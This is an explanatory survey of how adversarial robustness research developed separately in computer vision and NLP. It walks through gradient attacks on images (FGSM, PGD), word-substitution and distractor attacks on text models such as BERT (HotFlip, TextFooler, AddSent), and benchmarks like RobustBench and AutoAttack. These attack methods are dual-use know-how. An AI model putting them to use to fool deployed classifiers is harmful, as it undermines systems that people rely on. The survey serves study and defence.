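# Why robustness research in computer vision and language processing developed apart, and what has transferred between them

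## Adversarial examples and distribution shift in images and in text

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy or intended behaviour when someone alters its inputs, or when the inputs come from a different source than the training data. Computer vision, which builds models for images, and natural language processing (NLP), which builds them for text, both study robustness, but largely with separate definitions, attacks and test sets. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) offer a definition broad enough for both fields in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*.

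A model f learns from pairs (x, y), an input and its correct answer, which come from a distribution D. One can think of D as whatever process produced the training data. At test time the pairs (x′, y′) come from a different distribution D′, and the model's robustness is its expected accuracy there:

E₍ₓ′,ᵧ′₎~D′ [ f(x′) = y′ ]

The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expression is the model's expected accuracy on D′. The definition does not specify how D′ arises.

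In natural shift, nobody made D′ difficult on purpose. For example, a classifier trained on photographs is given sketches, or a system trained on edited prose is given dialect and grammatical slips. In synthetic shift, somebody changes existing test inputs, perhaps by adding random typos or by searching for the change that most degrades the model's performance. Such a search is an adversarial attack. An altered input that it finds is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong but a person would still give the original answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for images with changes too small to see.

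One formula covers both kinds of shift, but they behave differently. A set of sketches is the same for every model, while an attack usually builds a new D′ for each model from that model's weaknesses. Progress on one also need not carry over to the other. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, Taori and colleagues (2020) found that vision models made robust to synthetic shifts might gain little or no robustness to natural ones. When the survey appeared, researchers had studied this question much less in NLP.

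### Pixels, norm balls and gradient attacks

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour picture in the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values in total. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, though many papers divide by 255 so that the range runs from 0 to 1. The classifier's input is therefore one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and an attacker alters the picture by adding a list of 3,072 numbers, δ, to its values.

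Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All the inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original form a norm ball, which under L-infinity is a box where each value may move up or down by up to ε independently of the rest. Which of two changes counts as larger can depend on the norm. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 under both, so it is the smaller change under L2 but much the larger under L-infinity.

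Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for preferring the L-infinity norm. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every value changes by less than that. Larger values of ε, the maximum change allowed to each value, depend on a looser judgement about what people notice. ε also has an upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which makes correct classification impossible.

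Within the box, the attacker wants the point where the model does worst. Every classifier of this kind has a loss L, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer y a low probability. During training, the gradient of the loss shows how to change the model's parameters θ. An attacker leaves θ alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image, which gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size in that direction:

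x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

With ε = 8/255, FGSM changes a pixel's red value from 120 to 128 if the gradient for that value is positive, or to 112 if it is negative. A value of 252 with a positive gradient would become 260, which exceeds the 8-bit maximum, so the attacker clips it to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes this clipping step in its description of the method.

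Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why such small changes work, starting from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and there are n inputs, changing each input by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to have the same weakness, and their attack at ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits. When they trained such a network on digits with random noise of ±ε, it still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits. Theorists are still working to explain the weakness, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*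 (2026) studies it in a standard design for image models.

FGSM has an obvious limit. The gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image, and a single full-size step ignores any curvature on the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that its designers built it to be fast and not to find the best attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made their main tool, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

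xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the box back to its edge. With steps of 2/255, the red value of 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would make it 130, and the projection would return it to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value reverses direction, which cannot happen in FGSM. Mądry and colleagues began each run at a random point in the box. In one experiment they restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they added that there might be isolated points with higher loss that PGD never finds.

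### What the attacker may do and know

A robustness figure means little without its threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. A typical threat model for images allows any change within an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 and counts any wrong answer as a success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer.

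The main distinction in what attackers know about a model is between white-box and black-box access. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng et al., 2019) describes a white-box attacker as one with access to the model's internals, such as its architecture and parameters. FGSM and PGD need this access to compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks it, but can send the model many inputs and watch how its outputs change, or attack a substitute model and hope that the result transfers. It often does. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already reported that different networks tend to fail on the same altered images.

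Mądry and colleagues measured how much an attacker's access to a network matters, using a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on adversarial images to make it more robust. None of the attacks changed any pixel value by more than 8/255 of its full range.

| Attack | Network that supplies the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the target itself | 50.0% |
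| PGD, 20 steps | the target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on unaltered images only | 86.0% |

The first row gives clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test inputs. The others give robust accuracy, which text papers often call accuracy under attack. The network is the same in every row, yet someone who tried only the last attack would have thought it almost invulnerable. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it and failed attacks can't prove that none would succeed.

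The arithmetic is easy to get wrong because attackers skip inputs that the model already misclassifies. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to a software library for attacking text models, gives an example with 200 film reviews. The model classified 157 correctly, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of those 157 and failed on 29, so its success rate was 81.5%, but the model's accuracy under attack was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

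### Words, embeddings and substitution attacks

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which may be characters, pieces of words or whole words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. Vectors for words are called word embeddings, and training tends to place words that occur in similar contexts near each other. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a film-review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 words and 128 numbers per word. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, as it does with respect to pixels, so an attacker can compute an FGSM step from the vector for "best", but the step ends at a point that belongs to no word. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) describes the space of texts as neither continuous nor convex. Averaging two photographs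 gives a blended photograph, but no word corresponds to the point halfway between "best" and "worst". Rounding an altered pixel to a whole number keeps almost all of the change, but moving to the nearest word usually undoes a small step, because the nearest word is still the original one.

Adversarial examples can be harder to search for in text than in images, even when there are far fewer candidates. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word in a film review to be replaced by any word on a short list of similar ones, so that "best" could become "better", "films" could become "movies" and "made" could become "delivered". The set of all resulting reviews is a text counterpart of the norm ball, with a median size of 10³¹ for reviews from IMDB, a film website. An 8/255 box around a CIFAR-10 picture contains roughly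 10³⁷⁸⁰ distinct images if no pixel value lies near 0 or 255, but it is easier to search because every point the search passes through is a legitimate image.

Papernot and colleagues got around the gaps between words by choosing, at each position, the dictionary word whose direction from the current word best matched the sign of the gradient. They changed about 9 words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, and the classifier misclassified all 2,000 of its training reviews. But their procedure did not require the new word to mean anything like the old one, so a favourable review might no longer be favourable after nine replacements.

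*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem with a white-box method that estimates how much the loss would rise if token b replaced token a, by subtracting the gradient entry for a from the entry for b. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank every possible swap. This worked well for single characters because people can read through a typo. The median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% on the altered texts. With words, the method could turn "good" into "bad", in which case the model should change its answer. The authors therefore required the two words to have close embeddings and the same part of speech, and excluded function words such as "the". Under those rules they could produce just 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

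Later word-substitution attacks found many more adversarial examples by allowing more swaps and looser rules. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a well-known black-box attack that uses only the model's answers and confidence scores, not its gradients. Suppose a review contains the phrase "one of the best films of the year" and the model is 95% confident that the review is positive (the confidence figures in this example are invented).

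The attack first ranks the words by how far the model's confidence falls when each is deleted. Confidence might fall to 70% without "best" and to 90% without "films", so "best" comes first and "films" second. The attack then removes function words from the list. For "best", it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, using embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together, and discards any with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate sentence encoder to check that the whole text still has a similar meaning. If any surviving candidates change the model's answer, the attack chooses the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word. In this example, replacing "best" with "better" might lower confidence only to 60%, so the attack moves on to "films".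 Replacing "films" with "movies" then lowers confidence in "positive" to 45%, so the model classifies the review as negative and the search stops.

The procedure is greedy because it settles one word before going on to the next and does not look for combinations. On IMDB reviews, Jin and colleagues used it to cut the accuracy of BERT, a Google language model then among the best available, from 90.9% to 13.6%. They replaced 6.1% of the words and queried the model 1,134 times per review on average.

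Researchers disagree about how many of these altered reviews keep their original meaning. Jin and colleagues' human judges rated the altered texts as similar in meaning to the originals. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, suspected that people do not look closely when they compare two long, nearly identical texts, so they showed raters the individual swaps instead. In context, only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above "somewhat agree" on whether they preserved the meaning. If the swaps were independent, every swap would meet that threshold in about 6% of attacks with two swaps and about 1% of attacks with three. After accounting for how many words each attack replaced, the researchers estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks, across four methods, did not preserve meaning.

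That estimate is harsher than it looks, for two reasons. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler with a minimum word similarity of 0.5, which allows more distant words than the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues describe. They also asked about meaning, whereas an attack on a sentiment classifier only has to preserve the sentiment. "One of the better movies" is fainter praise than "one of the best films", so a strict rater would reject the swap, yet most readers would still call the review positive. But altered texts can fail even this easier standard. Wang and colleagues cite a separate check of several text-alteration methods, in which a significant share of the altered texts no longer had their original label or left human raters in sharp disagreement about it.

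## How two separate literatures formed

Image researchers began altering inputs because they had noticed odd behavior in neural networks. Language researchers had been writing difficult test sentences for decades to find out which parts of a language a program could handle. By 2017 both groups were calling their altered inputs adversarial examples, though they often meant different things by the term.

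### Images: a puzzle becomes a security problem

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which appeared in December 2013, presented images altered to fool a classifier as a puzzle rather than a threat. A tiny change to a photograph does not change what it shows, so the authors expected a good classifier to give the same answer everywhere in a small region around each image. To test this, they searched for the smallest change, in L2 norm, that would produce a chosen wrong label, and the search succeeded on every image they tried. Random noise caused far fewer errors. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, the classifier still got about half of them right, but it got none right after adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large.

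The first use for these images was to improve ordinary accuracy. Vision researchers already collected the training images that a model got wrong and trained on them more heavily, and adversarial examples gave them a new supply. Training a small digit classifier partly on adversarial examples brought its error on unaltered digits below 1.2%. Standard remedies for overfitting gave 1.6% or, with more care, about 1.3%. Searching for these examples was too slow for wide use in training until FGSM provided a faster method a year later. Goodfellow and colleagues generated fresh examples throughout training, and their network's error on FGSM-altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

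Security researchers then took up the subject. By April 2016, when Papernot and colleagues wrote about text, they could cite a taxonomy of attackers, a black-box attack, and a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first network's output probabilities. Its inventors presented it at a leading security conference that year, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced attacks that defeated it within months. Mądry and colleagues followed in 2017 with PGD and a training method built around it. The exchange moved this fast partly because researchers required the changes to an image to be small under a norm, so one group could test its attack on another's defence without first debating whether the image still showed the same object.

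### Language: test suites and a game between two players

A challenge set is a test set built by hand or by rule to expose one suspected weakness of a model. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace the practice back to the evaluation of translation programs around 1990. An ordinary test set reflects how often each construction occurs in real text, so a program can mishandle a rare construction and hardly lose a point. A challenge set can cover constructions systematically, keep everything else in the sentence fixed, and include ungrammatical sentences that a program should reject. Belinkov and Glass say the practice lapsed for a couple of decades before it revived, and they guess that large statistical evaluations had displaced it.

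Domain adaptation, another older line of work, deals with programs trained on one kind of text, such as news, that have to work on another, such as product reviews. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from robustness in the newer sense because in domain adaptation the developer can use some data from the new domain, while robustness research usually assumes that nobody has seen any of it in advance.

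The word "adversarial" had also entered language research before the image work began. *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language* (Smith, 2012) appeared 17 months before *Intriguing properties*. Researchers usually scored a program by how closely it matched the grammatical labels that human experts had given to a text. Smith objected that this method rewards a program for imitating particular annotators and cannot compare two theories of grammar that use different labels. Smith proposed adversarial evaluation as a remedy.

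His alternative was a game. A player he called Zellig, after the linguist Zellig Harris, takes a real sentence and corrupts it. A second player, Claude, after the information theorist Claude Shannon, sees both versions in random order and has to pick the real one. If Zellig is a linguist, each corruption is a prediction from a theory about what makes a sentence ill-formed. Zellig can also be a program, and one recipe is to take the string y to which a language model p assigns the highest probability among those close to the original x:

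y = argmax p(x′), over all x′ with 1 ≤ Δ(x′, x) ≤ δ

Here Δ might count the positions at which the two strings differ, and δ is the largest number allowed. The constraint closely resembles a norm ball, but the scoring is reversed. A classifier should give an altered photograph the same label as the original, whereas a model should react to Zellig's altered sentence because that sentence is supposed to be defective.

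### Jia and Liang's distractor sentences

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) combined the image researchers' sense of the word with this older tradition. Jia and Liang tested programs on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs whose answers are each a stretch of the paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures how much the words of a program's answer overlap with those of the correct answer. The best program at the time scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%, so the task looked nearly solved.

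Jia and Liang saw paraphrasing as the direct counterpart of an invisible pixel change, but rejected it because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and no program could paraphrase reliably enough. Instead, they left the reading passage unchanged and added a sentence at the end that resembled the question but didn't answer it.

The main method, AddSent, starts by changing the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaces "ABC" with "NBC", a nearby word in embedding space, and "domestic" with its antonym "foreign". It then takes a fake answer of the right grammatical type from a fixed list, here "Central Park", and uses about 50 hand-written rules to turn the question and answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others remove any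 version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the true answer. AddSent tries all the remaining versions on the program and keeps the one that harms its performance most. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one of them at random and needs no access to the program.

A different method, AddAny, ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions repeatedly. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the program's expected score most. AddCommon works the same way but doesn't take words from the question.

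| Addition to the paragraph | Average F1, sixteen programs | Average F1, four programs | F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddSent | 36.4 | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 46.6 | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddAny | – | 6.7 | – |
| AddCommon | – | 46.1 | – |

People's scores drop under AddSent mostly because it takes the worst of up to five attempts and people make occasional mistakes anyway. With one random distractor, people lost only 3.4 points. When AddSent made one of the four programs go wrong, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the distractors that had fooled one program and found only one that a reader could take as answering the question.

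Jia and Liang described image models as too sensitive, because they treat two nearly identical pictures as different, and reading programs as too stable, because they treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. Both fields calculate robustness the same way, by altering inputs without changing the correct answer and averaging the scores. Jia and Liang replaced the requirement that the alteration be small with one based on meaning. An added sentence is plainly visible, but it counts as harmless if its meaning doesn't change the correct answer.

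They also tried a simpler form of the image researchers' remedy, generating one uncorrected distractor for each training question and retraining a program on the original and altered questions together. Its score against AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, the retrained program scored 39.2, hardly better than the original program's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few stock names.

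Later work of this kind often produced new test data. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) lists a version of AddSent with more varied distractors, which was meant to stop programs from learning such shortcuts, and SQuAD 2.0, which added questions the paragraph does not answer.

From 2018, researchers found that some shortcuts came from the way people had written the data. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Wang and colleagues report that Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found models likely to identify the answer from the second sentence alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that annotators had often produced a contradiction by negating the first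 sentence, so words such as "no" and "never" became clues to the answer. Such accidental clues are called annotation artefacts. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set around another clue, word overlap. It includes pairs of sentences that share most of their words although the second does not follow from the first.

### The technical explanations

The surveys first attribute the split to discrete input. Belinkov and Glass divide this into two problems: an attacker cannot take a gradient with respect to a word itself, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences. The substitution attacks in the previous section get around the first problem fairly well. The second has been harder to solve, as the dispute over TextFooler's swaps shows.

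A reader can see that a word has changed, so text attackers aim to preserve the meaning rather than to go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues mention a partial exception. People often read straight past scrambled letters, so some character changes are visible but easy to ignore.

Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas changing one pixel does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Papernot and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when their attack changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Their classifier changed its answer, but most readers would see a garbled complaint. They left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

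Vocabulary matters more for natural distribution shift than for attacks. Photographs and sketches use the same pixel values, from 0 to 255, and differ in how often each combination occurs. Two bodies of text may not share the same words, especially if they are in different languages, so a text model may receive inputs containing words that never occurred in its training data.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, add a difficulty in proving that a model is robust. They represented whole sentences as lists of 384 numbers and used a program to try to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same throughout a box around each one. The largest box they could verify had ε = 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a network trained on images of clothing. The closest sentences in their data were 0.05 apart, 50 times the 0.001 they could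 verify, so a successful proof would probably cover no sentence except the original. Their other three differences follow Wang and colleagues' list almost word for word, so the two papers should not count as independent sources.

The time needed to generate altered text also kept image defences out of language research for a while. Adversarial training needs new altered inputs at every training step. Gradients supply them quickly for images, but for text, AddSent relied on crowdworkers and AddAny could query a program thousands of times for one question. Jia and Liang called adversarial training infeasible wherever only slow attacks exist.

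Speech would be a good test of how much of the split discreteness explains, because its content is language but a recording is a long list of numbers, and an attacker can add a small δ to it as to a photograph. If discrete input drove the fields apart, research on speech recognition should resemble research on images. Two narrower cases, neither of them speech, fit that prediction. Papernot and colleagues attacked a network of the same general family as their review classifier, but one that read sequences of plain numbers. With no dictionary to search, they changed the input values that most influenced the outputs they wanted to move. The data were synthetic, though, and they showed a single example without measuring success rates. Belinkov and Glass cite a 2018 attack on image captioning that altered pixels to make a model produce chosen words or captions. The output was language, but the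 input was continuous, and the method was a standard image attack.

These cases suggest that the form of the input determines which attack is convenient. It cannot explain why linguists were writing test suites around 1990, or why Jia and Liang wanted to know whether a program could tell NBC from ABC. Explaining that work requires looking at what the researchers were trying to learn.

### Venues, tasks and aims

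Researchers published for different audiences. Zhang and colleagues took the papers for their 2019 survey of text attacks mainly from seven conferences, four in computational linguistics and three in general AI. Jia and Liang presented their work at EMNLP, one of the four computational linguistics conferences. Papernot and colleagues' attack on film reviews appeared at an IEEE conference on military communications, according to the bibliography of *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). Zhang and colleagues call Jia and Liang the first to consider adversarial examples for text networks, although Papernot and colleagues had posted their paper 15 months earlier.

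The tasks also differed. Much of the early image work attacked classifiers, which give one label per picture. Language researchers also studied translation and reading comprehension, and an altered sentence can have many acceptable translations. Wang and colleagues note that robustness is less well defined for such tasks, because nobody has a reliable way to check automatically whether a new output is still right.

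Security and linguistic analysis call for different evidence. Someone defending a system needs to know whether any attack within the rules succeeds, even one that looks like static. A linguist wants to know what the program has failed to learn. Static does little to show this, but a distractor about NBC points to a particular missing ability. Belinkov and Glass therefore treat adversarial examples as one way of analysing a model, alongside visualising its internal activity and testing which grammatical facts it encodes.

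Whether researchers focused on security or analysis depended more on their research community than on whether they worked with images or text. Jia and Liang cite research on spam filters from long before *Intriguing properties*. Nine years before that famous image result, Dalvi and colleagues (2004) modelled spam detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Lowd and Meek (2005) then showed how an attacker could work out the weights of a linear filter and write messages to get past it. Both spam papers came out at a data-mining conference. *Intriguing properties*, by contrast, began as a question about how networks represent things.

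### How separate the fields were

The claim that the two fields developed apart rests largely on the judgement of people who have surveyed them. Wang and colleagues write that researchers had "separately explored" robustness in vision and NLP. Belinkov and Glass wrote in 2018 that work on text was more limited than work on images, and Casadio and colleagues still said much the same in 2022. These judgements are based on wide reading rather than citation data.

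Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, found about 100,000 records, which they narrowed to 35,800 distinct papers from 2012 to 2022, and summarised 380 of these. They found that different parts of machine learning used "robustness" in different ways, and they covered language separately because earlier surveys had neglected it. Their counts are for AI robustness as a whole and do not separate papers on images from papers on text.

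In the two early text papers, the language researchers cited more security work than the security researchers cited work on testing language programs, though two papers are too few to establish a general pattern. Jia and Liang cited five papers on adversarial images but not the film-review attack of the previous year. Their security citations include the spam-filter papers and a black-box attack on image models that Papernot had led. Papernot and colleagues listed 25 references, and the only one from a meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics is the source of their film reviews. They cited nothing on challenge sets or Smith's adversarial evaluation.

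Several people also worked in both fields from early on, so the separation was never complete. *Intriguing properties* compares its findings about image networks with earlier findings about word embeddings. Goodfellow and colleagues included the LSTM in their argument that networks are too linear, and Papernot and colleagues attacked that kind of network 16 months later. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2016 paper that applied adversarial training to word embeddings instead of pixels. Two years after his paper on distractor sentences, Robin Jia led the work on certified robustness to word substitutions, which uses a text counterpart of the norm ball.

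Language research was also split into separate literatures, which Li and colleagues list as adversarial robustness, generalisation to new domains, and dataset biases, including annotation artefacts. Researchers who study adversarial robustness usually report how often an attack succeeds and how many queries it needs, while the other two groups report ordinary accuracy on a fixed set of new examples. Li and colleagues place Jia and Liang's test set under dataset biases, despite the word "adversarial" in its title. They also warn that methods which help with one of these problems sometimes make a model worse at another.

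## How each field measures robustness

In 2021 each field gained a benchmark meant to make defences comparable. For images, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) presented a public leaderboard with one standard attack procedure. For text, *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defences against word-substitution attacks under common limits. The two benchmarks differ in what the attacker may change and how long the search may run, and they set almost opposite rules for what attacker and defender may know about each other.

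### Images: a fixed norm ball and four attacks

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change an attacker could make within the norm ball. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method stays practical as networks grow. Researchers instead use an upper bound from an attack or a lower bound from a mathematical proof, though the lower bound is often far below the true value. RobustBench uses only upper bounds.

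In RobustBench, the attacker has white-box access to the model and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or by 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger images. A separate CIFAR-10 leaderboard limits the L2 norm of the total change to 0.5. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that no allowed change should alter an image's correct label.

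Image researchers insist on full access to the model because so many defences looked strong and then failed. An attack such as PGD follows the gradient, so a defence can defeat it by making the gradient useless while leaving the model as fragile as before. For example, a network might first round every pixel value to one of 16 brightness levels. Most tiny changes disappear in the rounding, which makes the gradient zero and leaves PGD with no direction to follow. But a change that pushes a value across a rounding boundary still gets through, and an attacker can find such changes by replacing the rounding step with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

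Athalye and colleagues (2018) called this kind of failure obfuscated gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that they broke seven defences from one conference, ICLR 2018. Researchers concluded that anyone proposing a defence should test it with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. But the quality of such a test depends on the attacker's skill, and the attacker is usually the defence's own designer. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) examined several newly published defences that had come with adaptive tests, and still broke many of them with better adaptive attacks.

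Nobody can design a new attack for every entry on a leaderboard. Croce and colleagues therefore adopted AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had published in 2020. It runs four attacks that need no tuning:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss
- the same search with a different loss, a ratio of differences between the model's raw scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label
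- Square Attack, which is black-box and uses no gradients.

The second loss counters a simple way of hiding gradients. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the ordinary loss can round to zero. The second loss is a ratio of differences between scores, which the multiplication doesn't change, so the attacker still gets a usable gradient.

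Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests an image classifier with four attacks in sequence. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

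RobustBench excludes some models because its fixed procedure can't test every design. The excluded models have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that these features mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them once someone finds a reliable standard test.

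AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that meets the rules. On one defence, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the three white-box attacks had run. That is suspicious, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now flags results that may be unreliable, and the leaderboard also shows the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved.

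RobustBench's software page lists a robust accuracy of 59.53% for a 2019 CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, which used extra training data. In CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list, the top network, by Peng and colleagues, reaches 71.1%, so it still fails on almost three images in ten. The next two reach 70.7% and 66.1%. The list labels these results 2026, but its newest model dates from 2023, so the official record may be higher. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network kept 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Because that test is weaker than AutoAttack, the best models have gained at least 25 points since then.

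Later researchers have also questioned the fixed procedure itself. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models, which suggests that some leaderboard figures are still too high. He also cites Dai and colleagues (2023), who tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When each model faced the attack that lowered its accuracy most, accuracy fell below random guessing, though this result concerns attacks outside the leaderboard's scope. Talluri's single-author preprint summarises other people's papers, so it is a weaker source for these numbers than the papers themselves.

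### Text: four limits on the attacker

TextAttack, the software library behind several of the studies discussed here, builds an attack from four parts. A transformation generates possible changes, constraints rule out some of them, a search method selects which to try next, and a goal function defines success. A researcher can replace one part and keep the others fixed.

Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an earlier attack, GeneticAttack. GeneticAttack evolves a population of altered texts over many rounds, while TextFooler replaces one word at a time. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, John Morris and colleagues (2020) gave both searches the same constraints and used them to attack BERT on short film reviews.

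| Constraints | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter ones | 10.6% | 12.0% |

GeneticAttack's search was slightly better in both rows, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser constraints. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with less than 4 for changing the search, so a text attack's success rate means little unless the constraints are reported with it.

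Li and colleagues fixed four of them. The first concerns meaning. A sentence encoder turns the original text and the altered one into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, must be at least 0.84. The attacker may consider at most 50 synonyms for each word. The share of changed words is

ρ = (number of positions i where wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ) / L

where w and w′ are the original and altered texts and L is their length in words. This share may not exceed 30% on AG News, a set of news items that a model sorts by topic, or 10% on IMDB's longer film reviews. Finally, the attacker may query the model at most 50 × L times.

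Li and colleagues took the similarity limit from Jin and colleagues. They raised the limit on the number of synonyms until BERT's accuracy under attack almost stopped falling, at about 50, and set the limit on the share of changed words in a similar way. These two limits therefore mark the point beyond which more freedom barely helps the attacker, whereas an image researcher's ε is supposed to mark the point beyond which the label might change. Li and colleagues limited queries partly to protect defenders, because they thought almost no model could withstand a massive number of queries.

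An average AG News item has 44 words, so an attacker may change up to 13 of them and send up to 2,200 queries. More than 10³² altered versions satisfy the limits on changed words and synonyms, although the similarity check would reject many of those. TextFooler needed only 317 queries on average against an undefended BERT. A search that chooses replacements one word at a time can hardly use more than 50 queries per word, so the query limit mainly rules out searches like GeneticAttack's, which averaged over 3,200 queries on single-sentence reviews.

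| | RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3,072 pixel values | 44 words on average |
| May change | every value | 13 words |
| Options for each | up to 16 other brightness levels | up to 50 synonyms |
| Check on meaning | none beyond ε | similarity of at least 0.84 |
| Query limit | none | 2,200 |
| Attacker sees | the whole model | the model's confidence scores |
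| Defender may know | the norm ball | not the attacker's synonyms |
| Attacks | four, combined in one score | three, scored separately |

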